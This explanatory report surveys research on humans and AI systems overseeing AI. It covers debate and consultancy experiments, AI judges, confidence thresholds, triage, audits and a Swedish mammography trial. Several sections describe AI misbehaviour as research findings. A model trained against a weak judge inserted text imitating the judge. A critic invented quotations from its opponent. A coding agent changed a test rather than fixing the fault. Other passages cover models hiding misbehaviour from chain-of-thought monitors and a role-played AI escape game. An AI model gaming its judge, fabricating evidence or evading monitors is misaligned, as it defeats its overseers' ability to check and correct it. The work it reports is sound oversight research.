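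Another problem was that the physician's answer influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. Yet in 48% of a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list included all three of her diagnoses. When the AI hadn't seen a physician's answer, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. A physician may therefore mistake the AI's repetition of her own guess for independent confirmation.

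*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of AI models on 61 published cases. When the researchers added the reasoning of an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis, the models became 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include that diagnosis. GPT-4o fell by 29.8 points, while the best version of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on. A simpler precaution would be to have the AI give its opinion before it sees the clinician's.

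How much time people have for these remedies depends partly on how much time the AI saves. Pathologists in the lung trial took a median of 76 seconds per reading with the AI and 95 without it. But Wang and colleagues found no overall time difference across three studies of clinicians using language models. If a hospital uses the time saved to schedule more cases, its pathologists have no more time to check than before.

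### Loss of skill

All these remedies assume that the person can still tell a good answer from a bad one. Bainbridge worried that people lose skills they no longer practise, and an interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues about getting rusty at coding because AI now wrote everything. Two recent studies tried to measure such effects.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin report an experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Some were randomly assigned an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

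Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, it very probably caused the lower scores. Some people who used it to ask for explanations learned much more than those who let it write everything. But participants chose how to use it, so the people who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The experiment also lasted only one session and tested how well people acquired a new skill, so it can't show whether experienced programmers lose the skills they already have.

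*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

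This is closer to what Bainbridge feared, but it is weaker evidence of cause. The study did not randomly assign the tool to clinics, and it had no comparison group of similar clinics without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose much skill. She might instead have become less attentive when the tool was off, which could be easier to reverse.

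A better study would introduce the tool at randomly chosen clinics and regularly test all the doctors without it. It could also test whether doctors keep their skills better if they have to answer before seeing the tool's advice on some cases. If they do, answering first might be worth the extra minute or so per case even when it doesn't improve the immediate diagnosis.

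## Experiments with judges who know less than the AI

A physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis can draw on years of training, but someone with no legal training who must judge whether an AI has read a contract correctly has no such expertise. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them on the task.

To test such a method, researchers need a judge who knows less than the AI and an answer key to check the judge's answers. They usually give non-experts questions that experts have already settled. This is called *sandwiching* because the AI sits between a non-expert who needs its help and an expert who can mark the result.

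The methods are meant for questions that no expert can settle, but these experiments have to use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judges. A method that fails on these easier questions will probably fail on harder ones too, while success is encouraging but doesn't show that the method will work on harder ones. The gap in ability is also partly artificial, since researchers create it by hiding a text from the judge, choosing obscure topics or using a weaker AI as the judge. Someone who hasn't read an article lacks a few facts, which is a much smaller handicap than facing a system that reasons better than she does about everything.

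### How debate and consultancy work

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The judge first reads a question with two possible answers, picks one, and rates her confidence. The researchers then assign each answer to a separate copy of the same AI model. Each copy writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. In the next two rounds, each reads what its opponent wrote and responds. The judge reads the whole exchange and answers again.

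In *consultancy*, one AI system, the consultant, argues to a judge for an answer the researchers have assigned it. In most experiments, that answer is wrong half the time. The judge can usually question the consultant, but nobody argues the other side.

One debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false answer was that the country paid for research into such flights and lost interest when they proved unworkable.

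The debater with the true answer pointed to Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and wrote that American regulators had banned civil supersonic flight in 1973 because of sonic booms. The other debater wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and argued that the government had sensibly moved on after its research failed.

The false argument is coherent, since a ban would make no sense if there were no such aircraft. A judge who has heard of Concorde can dismiss it immediately. A judge who hasn't must work out which debater is inventing facts, and the rules forbid her to look anything up. But she knows that one side has named an aircraft and a date, and she can see whether the other side has a good reply. If she had faced only a consultant arguing for the false answer, she might never have heard of Concorde.

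### Why a lie might be harder to defend

Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Their central premise was that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater who wants to win will look for the weakest point in the opponent's case, which should be weaker if the case is false. The judge only has to recognise the flaw when someone shows it to her, rather than find it herself. This relies on checking an argument being easier than producing one.

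In the best case, debate between two AIs saves the judge a lot of work. Suppose an AI claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $500,000, when the true total is $490,000. The judge has no time to add them up. The opposing AI asks for separate totals for the first 512 invoices and the last 512. If the two totals add up to $500,000, at least one of them must be too high. The opponent picks out a half whose total is too high and asks for it to be split again. After ten splits only one invoice is left, and the judge can settle the dispute by looking at it.

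The main objection to debate is that the honest debater may not know where the error is. An argument might have 1,024 steps that all look plausible, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because it contradicts an established result, but be unable to find the false step. A judge who checks one step at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed a form of debate meant to reduce the risk, but their work is theoretical.

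The premise also depends on the judge. If she consistently prefers confident writing or answers that fit her existing beliefs, a dishonest debater can win by supplying either. Two advanced systems might also cooperate to deceive her instead of exposing each other.

### What human judges gained

Early experiments had mixed results. In studies by Julian Michael and others (2023) and Akbir Khan and others (2024), debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and others (2024) found that without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. Debate therefore seems to have helped mainly by bringing out quotations the judge lacked. This is useful, but it doesn't show that a judge can follow reasoning that is beyond her.

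Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 paid volunteers online for five experiments and kept the responses of 507 after exclusions. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as both debater and consultant, and gave the debaters no hidden text. The questions covered ten scientific and technical developments, such as 3D-printed organs and planets around other stars.

The main result comes from 92 of the 507 judges, who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 judges who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

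Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so 57.6% is not far above chance. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The starting figure was below 50% because about half the judges held a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues deliberately kept the two groups roughly balanced and wrote the false answers to fit the false beliefs. Judges who started with a false belief improved from 20% to 44%, which is still below chance. The others improved from 62% to 70%.

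The debates moved judges towards the truth rather than merely confusing them. The judges corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers and abandoned only four of their 38 correct ones. If they had all guessed, accuracy would also have risen from 41% towards 50%, but they would have abandoned about half of their correct answers. The judges who talked to a consultant corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers and abandoned 18 of 41 correct ones, which suggests that the consultant could lead them about equally well in either direction.

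Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after a debate. Consultancy left them no better informed, and such added confidence is dangerous in a supervisor because it gives her less reason to ask for a second opinion.

The comparison between the two methods is weaker than the headline result suggests. The consultancy group started ten percentage points higher, so it had less room to improve, and the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance. People questioned the consultant but only read the debate, so the methods differed in more than the number of AI systems. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

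The usual doubt about laboratory experiments applies too, since these were volunteers who each judged one short debate.

Ideally, a debate on one point would also correct an overseer's related mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 judges, who read a debate and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. After reading the debate about the American ban, for example, a judge might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

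#### Pooling several judges

Combining judges produced the best result. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in different experiments. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With ordinary majority voting, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

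p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 44% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 41%. The results fit this pattern. With weighted voting, groups in which most members began with a true belief ended at 86% accuracy, and groups in which most began with a false one ended at 44%. An organisation that wants to use a panel therefore needs some assurance that its members don't share a misconception.

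The voting figures reuse judgements that people had already made in the other experiments, so they aren't independent confirmation that debate works. Letting judges talk to one another didn't help. Among 127 people who discussed the debate in small groups, accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

Confidence also helped to identify the answers that were more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read a debate alone with those who had read one before a group discussion. Overall, 61.3% of their answers were right, compared with 75% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of answers met that threshold. An organisation could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a more reliable form of review, if it had one.

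#### Judges with strong views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers a subject on which people already had strong opinions. In the experiment, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued the cases, and the judges could question it in both debate and consultancy, which makes the comparison between the two fairer than Carro's.

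Over 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Most of the advantage came from judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. For the sceptics, the difference was about five points and could be due to chance.

These debates involved unequal information because Rahman and colleagues gave the AI systems reference sources to cite. This makes the result closer to those of the early experiments with hidden texts than to Carro's. Each person also judged several claims, so the 448 sessions provide less evidence than sessions with 448 different people would.

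In the consultancy sessions, a single AI often changed the judge's mind. When the consultant was right and the judge had started out wrong, the judge switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions. When the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right, the judge gave up the correct answer in 51%. The consultant was more persuasive when it was right, even without an opponent to challenge it.

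### A consultant who isn't told to lie

Beating a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is an easy test, and an unrealistic one, because companies don't sell assistants that do this on purpose. A more realistic alternative to debate is *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for the answer it would give anyway. If that answer is usually right, a judge can do well by always accepting it, and an oversight method has to do better than that to be useful.

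*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments that used this harder test. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to an AI they knew to be right most of the time. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

The AI alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the people who consulted it answered 71% correctly. Among those people, the ones who saw both arguments scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing both arguments helped on the questions the AI got wrong, but those were a quarter of the total.

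The people who corrected the AI often did so by questioning it until it contradicted itself. This tactic is sensible against a muddled system but would fail against one that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw the AI's answer, and half also got a list the same AI wrote of points to look up. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while the AI alone scored 75%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

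The AI models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both from 2023 and very weak by today's standards. A newer model would be right more often and would probably contradict itself less, so its remaining errors might be harder to find. But it might also write a much more useful list of things to check.

*Confirmation bias* also reanalyses a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with an AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who talked to the AI at length did worse than those who asked it one question or none. This suggests that some of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the AI said. That strategy helps only while people know things the AI doesn't, so it will help less as AI systems improve.

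### Using an AI as the judge

Even if debate helps people judge answers, a company uses far too many answers to train a model for people to judge them all. Companies therefore often use another AI as the judge, and some researchers hope that a weaker model that people trust could supervise a stronger one.

Rahman and colleagues instructed AI judges to adopt the background and beliefs of particular kinds of people. With debate, these judges reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona.

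Carro and colleagues were less successful. They tested eight AI models as judges without giving them a belief, and only GPT-5.2 clearly improved after reading the debates, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told the models to hold particular beliefs, two of the five commercial models improved significantly.

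The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rahman's 78.5% is a final score, and an AI judge can score well because it learned the answers in training, even if the debate taught it nothing. Carro and colleagues think this is why most of their AI judges started with high scores and had little room to improve. Several of those judges were also nearly as capable as the debater, so the results may not apply to much weaker judges.

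Larger panels of AI judges didn't solve the problem. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a copy that alone held the wrong answer. But panels of seven that mixed different models and personas improved through discussion, from 58% to 64%. This supports the earlier point that a second opinion is most useful when it comes from a different source.

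#### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps an AI judge. They were interested in debate as a *reward signal*. During training, a model learns to produce the kinds of answers the judge approves, including any wrong ones.

In one version of these experiments, an AI proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second AI, the critic, says whether it agrees. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. With a critic, the judge got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones in three of five pairings of models, mostly because it approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

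The critic helped only in pairings where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that didn't improve, the judge checked much less after receiving a critique and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. A supervisor who delegates checking to software can make the same mistake. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an organisation could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. It could also save money by using a single critique, which worked as well as a longer exchange.

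#### Training with a critic

All the studies described so far used finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Its rewards rose even as the share of correct answers fell. The model began to insert comments that imitated the judge or declared the problem flawed. By the time training was 60% complete, nearly all its answers contained such imitations. The judge's assessments became superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

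Training a critic at the same time largely prevented this. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for truly correct answers. Its accuracy also stayed high as training continued, which matters more because without an answer key, nobody can tell when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words to keep the contest balanced, but a subtle error may take more than that to explain. When they made the judge weaker still, the critic invented quotations from its opponent, and the judge often believed them.

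Kenton and colleagues think judges will usually end up exploited in this way unless researchers restrict the players. Their experiment is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it was limited to mathematics, where false claims are unusually easy to expose. The judge was also an AI of the same family as the debaters, and a human judge might fall for different tricks.

### When the gap in ability grows

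Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the supervised system pulls ahead. They borrowed the Elo system, which rates chess players. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, the weaker player's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

When two players have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points below its opponent has about a 9% chance. As a rough measure of AI models' general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings based on public votes for the better of two chatbot answers. They then had models play four games, in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat it, and worked out how skill at each game depended on general ability.

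In one of the four games, villagers try to identify a killer among them. The other three were debate, a search for sabotage hidden in computer code, and a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from the company that built it. When the AI was 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability, the overseer's estimated chance of success was 13.5% in the villagers' game, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. It was 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time.

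These estimates already account for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises an even stronger one. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time.

Debate was promising in one way, because on most question sets more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If this continued to hold, improving the judge would help even against very persuasive systems. In the code game, general ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models more often produced working sabotage, though it was no harder to spot.

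All the players were AI models, and the researchers had told some of them to behave deceptively. Much of the hidden sabotage would have been obvious to a person. Nobody has measured human supervisors on the same scale, so a company can't use the percentages to decide how far a system's abilities may safely exceed those of its staff. The finding that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability grows is more believable than any of the exact figures.

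### What written reasoning can tell a reader

A judge in a debate usually sees only what the debaters choose to show her. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, before each answer the model wrote private notes that neither the judge nor the critic could read. Such notes are called a *chain of thought*. Many AI models write their intermediate steps in ordinary language, so a supervisor, or more often a program she uses, can read them.

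A supervisor can learn things from the notes that the result doesn't show. For example, if a coding agent writes that it can't fix a fault and will change the test instead, the supervisor learns why the test now passes. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI has said monitoring these notes helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models.

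A model may leave the steps that matter out of its notes. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's description of *monitorability* as the extent to which the notes contain incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. An admission of misbehaviour in the notes is strong evidence, but how much clean notes prove depends on how often a misbehaving model's notes reveal what it did.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its tasks and its notes reveal this 80% of the time. If a supervisor finds nothing suspicious in the notes for a task, the chance that the model misbehaved falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the notes reveal misbehaviour only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.8%, so she has learned little from them.

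An answer can also be wrong even when the notes look clean. A model can openly write down mistaken reasoning, and a reader who couldn't solve the problem may not notice the mistake. Written reasoning is therefore better for revealing what a model is trying to do than for making up for what a supervisor doesn't know. A company could also make the notes unreliable by rewarding models for notes that look innocent, since a model might learn to write such notes without behaving any better, much as Kenton's model learned to please its judge.

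In a 2025 paper that Gizmodo mentions, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Several safety experts were more worried that other companies would go further and eventually build models whose reasoning people can't read at all, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other developers might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

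## Methods and trials that choose which cases a human should see

Even with a good critic to help her, a supervisor can examine only some of a system's decisions. An organisation can let her pick them by instinct, or it can design a selection method and test how well it works. The method might select cases where the system is unsure, cases where she would probably do better than the system, cases that could do the most harm, or a random sample.

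### Confidence thresholds

With a *confidence threshold*, the system decides alone only when it is sure enough. It answers every case and reports its confidence in each answer. The organisation first runs it on cases with known answers, to find the level of confidence above which it is right often enough. On new cases, the organisation accepts answers above that level and sends the rest to a person. If c is the share of cases it accepts, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share that the person gets right among the cases she receives, the overall share of right answers is

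c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Suppose the organisation accepts 80% of the answers, 95% of those are right, and the person gets 90% of the remaining cases right. Then 94% of all the answers are right (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94).

The method works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and systems differ in this even when they are equally accurate. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Half of the cases were used to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. On the first half, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly on its own and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach the required 95% confidence that at least 76% of the final answers would be right,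 a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

A target of 76% is modest. By the formula above, about 16% of the answers accepted without review were wrong for Sonnet 5, and about 22% for GPT-5.4.

Chatrath and colleagues used no human reviewers in this study. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, although the cases that a threshold sends to people are probably harder than average. If reviewers were right only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still meet the requirement at its chosen threshold, but GPT-5.4 would not.

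The amount of review also depends on how many confidence levels a system uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and it met the requirement only when every case went to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than necessary. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 at this one target is therefore only a rough measure of how much they differ.

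A threshold that works on average can also fail badly for a small group. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) describes a model that sorted tweets into three classes, including tweets in languages it had never seen. With one threshold for all languages, it labelled 16.8% of the Tigrinya tweets without human help and got only 37.6% of those right, about as good as guessing. A separate threshold for Tigrinya sent 95% of Tigrinya tweets to people, but it was based on a few hundred examples, and someone had to suspect a problem with the language before collecting them.

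### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, a model predicts for each case whether a person or the system will do better. To train it, an organisation collects cases with known answers and records what both the system and its staff decided. The model learns from these records which kinds of cases the system and the staff each tend to get wrong. It then estimates how likely each is to be right on a new case, and the case goes to a person if her advantage justifies her time.

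Suppose a system has a 60% chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and a doctor has a 50% chance. On a sharp scan of a rare condition, the system has a 90% chance and the doctor 99%. A confidence threshold of 80% would send the doctor the blurred scan, which the system reads better, and leave the sharp scan to the system. Learning to defer would send her only the sharp scan, which she reads better.

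The organisation needs the doctor's decisions on many cases, including the kinds she will no longer see once the method is in use. It also has to assume that she will keep performing as she did when it collected those decisions. Her performance may change if she sees only hard cases or loses practice on easy ones.

The method is better suited to dividing work than to overseeing a system. As the system improves, the doctor gets fewer cases, and once it is better than she is at every kind of case, she gets none. She could still have caught some of its errors, because she may be right in some cases where the system is wrong, even if she is right less often overall.

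### Risk-based triage and random audit

*Risk-based triage* considers both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, as does the condition for when a decision is worth checking. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 costs $1,000 on average, so it should rank above a 20% chance of losing $500, which costs $100. The organisation gives each case a risk score and decides how much review each level of risk will get. For example, the riskiest cases might get two reviewers and the safest none.

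Code reviewers already do something similar informally. The 239 practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said they put effort into an AI-written pull request when it was limited in scope, explained why the project needed it, and included evidence beyond the automatic tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. These signs show whether a request will be easy to review, but not whether it is safe, because a small, well-explained change can still break something important.

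A *random audit* is a careful examination of cases chosen by lottery, including ones that every other method would skip. It catches few errors and is mainly a way to estimate how many there are.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them are wrong, and the staff can review 500. If they choose at random, they will meet 5 errors on average. If a program flags 500 cases that include 60 of the errors, they will meet 60. The other 40 errors are among the 9,500 cases that nobody has read. If the staff find time to audit 300 of these at random, their chance of meeting at least one error is about

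1 − (1 − 40/9,500)^300 = 72%.

On average, the reviewers will see only 1.3 of the 40 errors. If the 300 audits had to come out of their original 500 reviews, they could review only 200 flagged cases. They would then see 24 errors among the flagged cases instead of 60, assuming the errors are spread evenly. By the rule that Lijo applies to audits, even if all 300 audited decisions were correct, there could still be about 95 errors among the 9,500.

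### Why people miss rare errors

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error she meets. In practice she will miss some, and probably a larger share when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

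When people expect to find nothing, they look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that it is clear, and become more reluctant to report a target, according to studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in radiologists and American airport screeners. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

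Triage therefore shows a reviewer more errors and probably makes her better at noticing them. In the example, errors make up 12% of the flagged cases but only 1% of randomly chosen ones. She is probably worse at noticing errors in the audit, because only 0.4% of the unflagged cases are wrong. If she misses 30% of the errors there, her chance of finding at least one falls from 72% to about 59%. The effect may not be equally strong for someone reading contracts or code, since the experiments mostly tested people searching images.

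To keep screeners alert, airports use software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. She sees threats more often, and her employer learns how often she misses them. A company could likewise plant known errors in AI work. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, she probably catches about 70% of the real ones, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

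The evidence that planting improves detection is mixed. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases to breast screening was no better at detecting cancer than having two people read each image. Planted errors are therefore more clearly useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

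### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's MASAI trial tested triage in a real screening service, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to this standard method or to reading with AI support. A computer made the assignment after each examination. The radiologists knew the assignment, but the women and the staff who took the images did not.

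In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were instructed to read the images before switching the marks on.

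The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. A radiologist who knows that an examination is high-risk should search it more carefully, and one who knows it is low-risk should be less inclined to call a healthy woman back for tests.

The two groups were almost equal in size, so their totals are directly comparable:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
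| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. Some cancers would never have harmed the patient, so finding more isn't always good. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and none of these were of the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless.

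*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. They are the trial's main outcome because they show what screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, so the AI method narrowly passed.

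Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced these results as "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer interval cancers with AI support, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Interval cancers also aren't all mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening images from 119 interval cancers in Switzerland and saw signs of cancer in only 37.

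Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many belong to each group.

The trial tested triage and the marks on the images together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The reduction in work clearly comes from triage, but the marks may have contributed more to the detection of extra cancers.

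#### Why it worked

Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and 14 had over five years' experience. They were also willing to overrule the software. They were told to call back women whose scores were in about the top 1% unless the finding was obviously harmless, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

The radiologists also found out whether they were right, because a biopsy soon settled most of the cases they called back and the cancer registry showed many of the cancers they had missed. Hernström and colleagues suggest that seeing the results for women they had called back may have taught the radiologists to work better with the AI as the trial went on.

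The task hardly changed, either. Every examination was meant to answer the same question, and the trial used one make of X-ray machine and one version of the software. A code reviewer gets a different problem with each pull request, the AI tools that write the code may change every few months, and she may never hear about the defects she approved.

These conditions probably explain much of the success, but the trial didn't vary them, so it can't show which mattered most. It also took place in one region of a country that calls back few women. Even with these advantages, it needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare, and few companies will ever test their triage this thoroughly. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that after the first 80,033 women, the difference in cancers found at screening was still not statistically significant.

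### What the supervisor never sees

The main objection to triage is that the software decides which cases its supervisor never sees. MASAI largely avoided this problem, because a radiologist still read every examination and the software only decided whether a second radiologist would too. In the example with 10,000 decisions, nobody reads the 9,500 unflagged cases. The staff would find the same 60 errors whether the unread cases contained 40 more or 400, so they can't learn from the flagged cases how many errors the flag misses. If the company then trains the flag on the errors they find, it may get better only at finding errors like those.

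Mammography shows how this could happen. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of a program that scores mammograms. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer version to 93.5%, but both gave their highest score to only about 45% of the interval cancers. A hospital that judged the update by the cancers its radiologists had found would see a clear improvement, though the program was no better at picking out the cancers that screening had missed. Many of those may have been invisible at the time, as in the Swiss study, so probably no program could have picked them all out.

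A random audit is a good reply to this objection when the same kind of error keeps happening. If staff audit 300 unflagged cases from every batch of 10,000, and each batch has 40 hidden errors, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one by the end of the second batch and a 98% chance by the end of the third. They can then look for more errors of the same kind and fix the flag.

The audit is much less likely to catch errors that are few or concentrated in a small group. If only five of the 9,500 unread decisions are wrong, an audit of 300 has about a 15% chance of including one. Suppose all five are among 100 cases from customers who write in a language the system handles badly. Auditing 30 of those cases would have an 84% chance of finding an error, with a tenth of the work. Organisations should therefore audit some cases from every group they have reason to worry about, but this won't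 help with a group nobody has thought of.

Audits also do not protect against a single disastrous decision. Auditing 300 of 9,500 cases gives about a 3% chance of including any particular one, and the audit may come too late to stop the damage.
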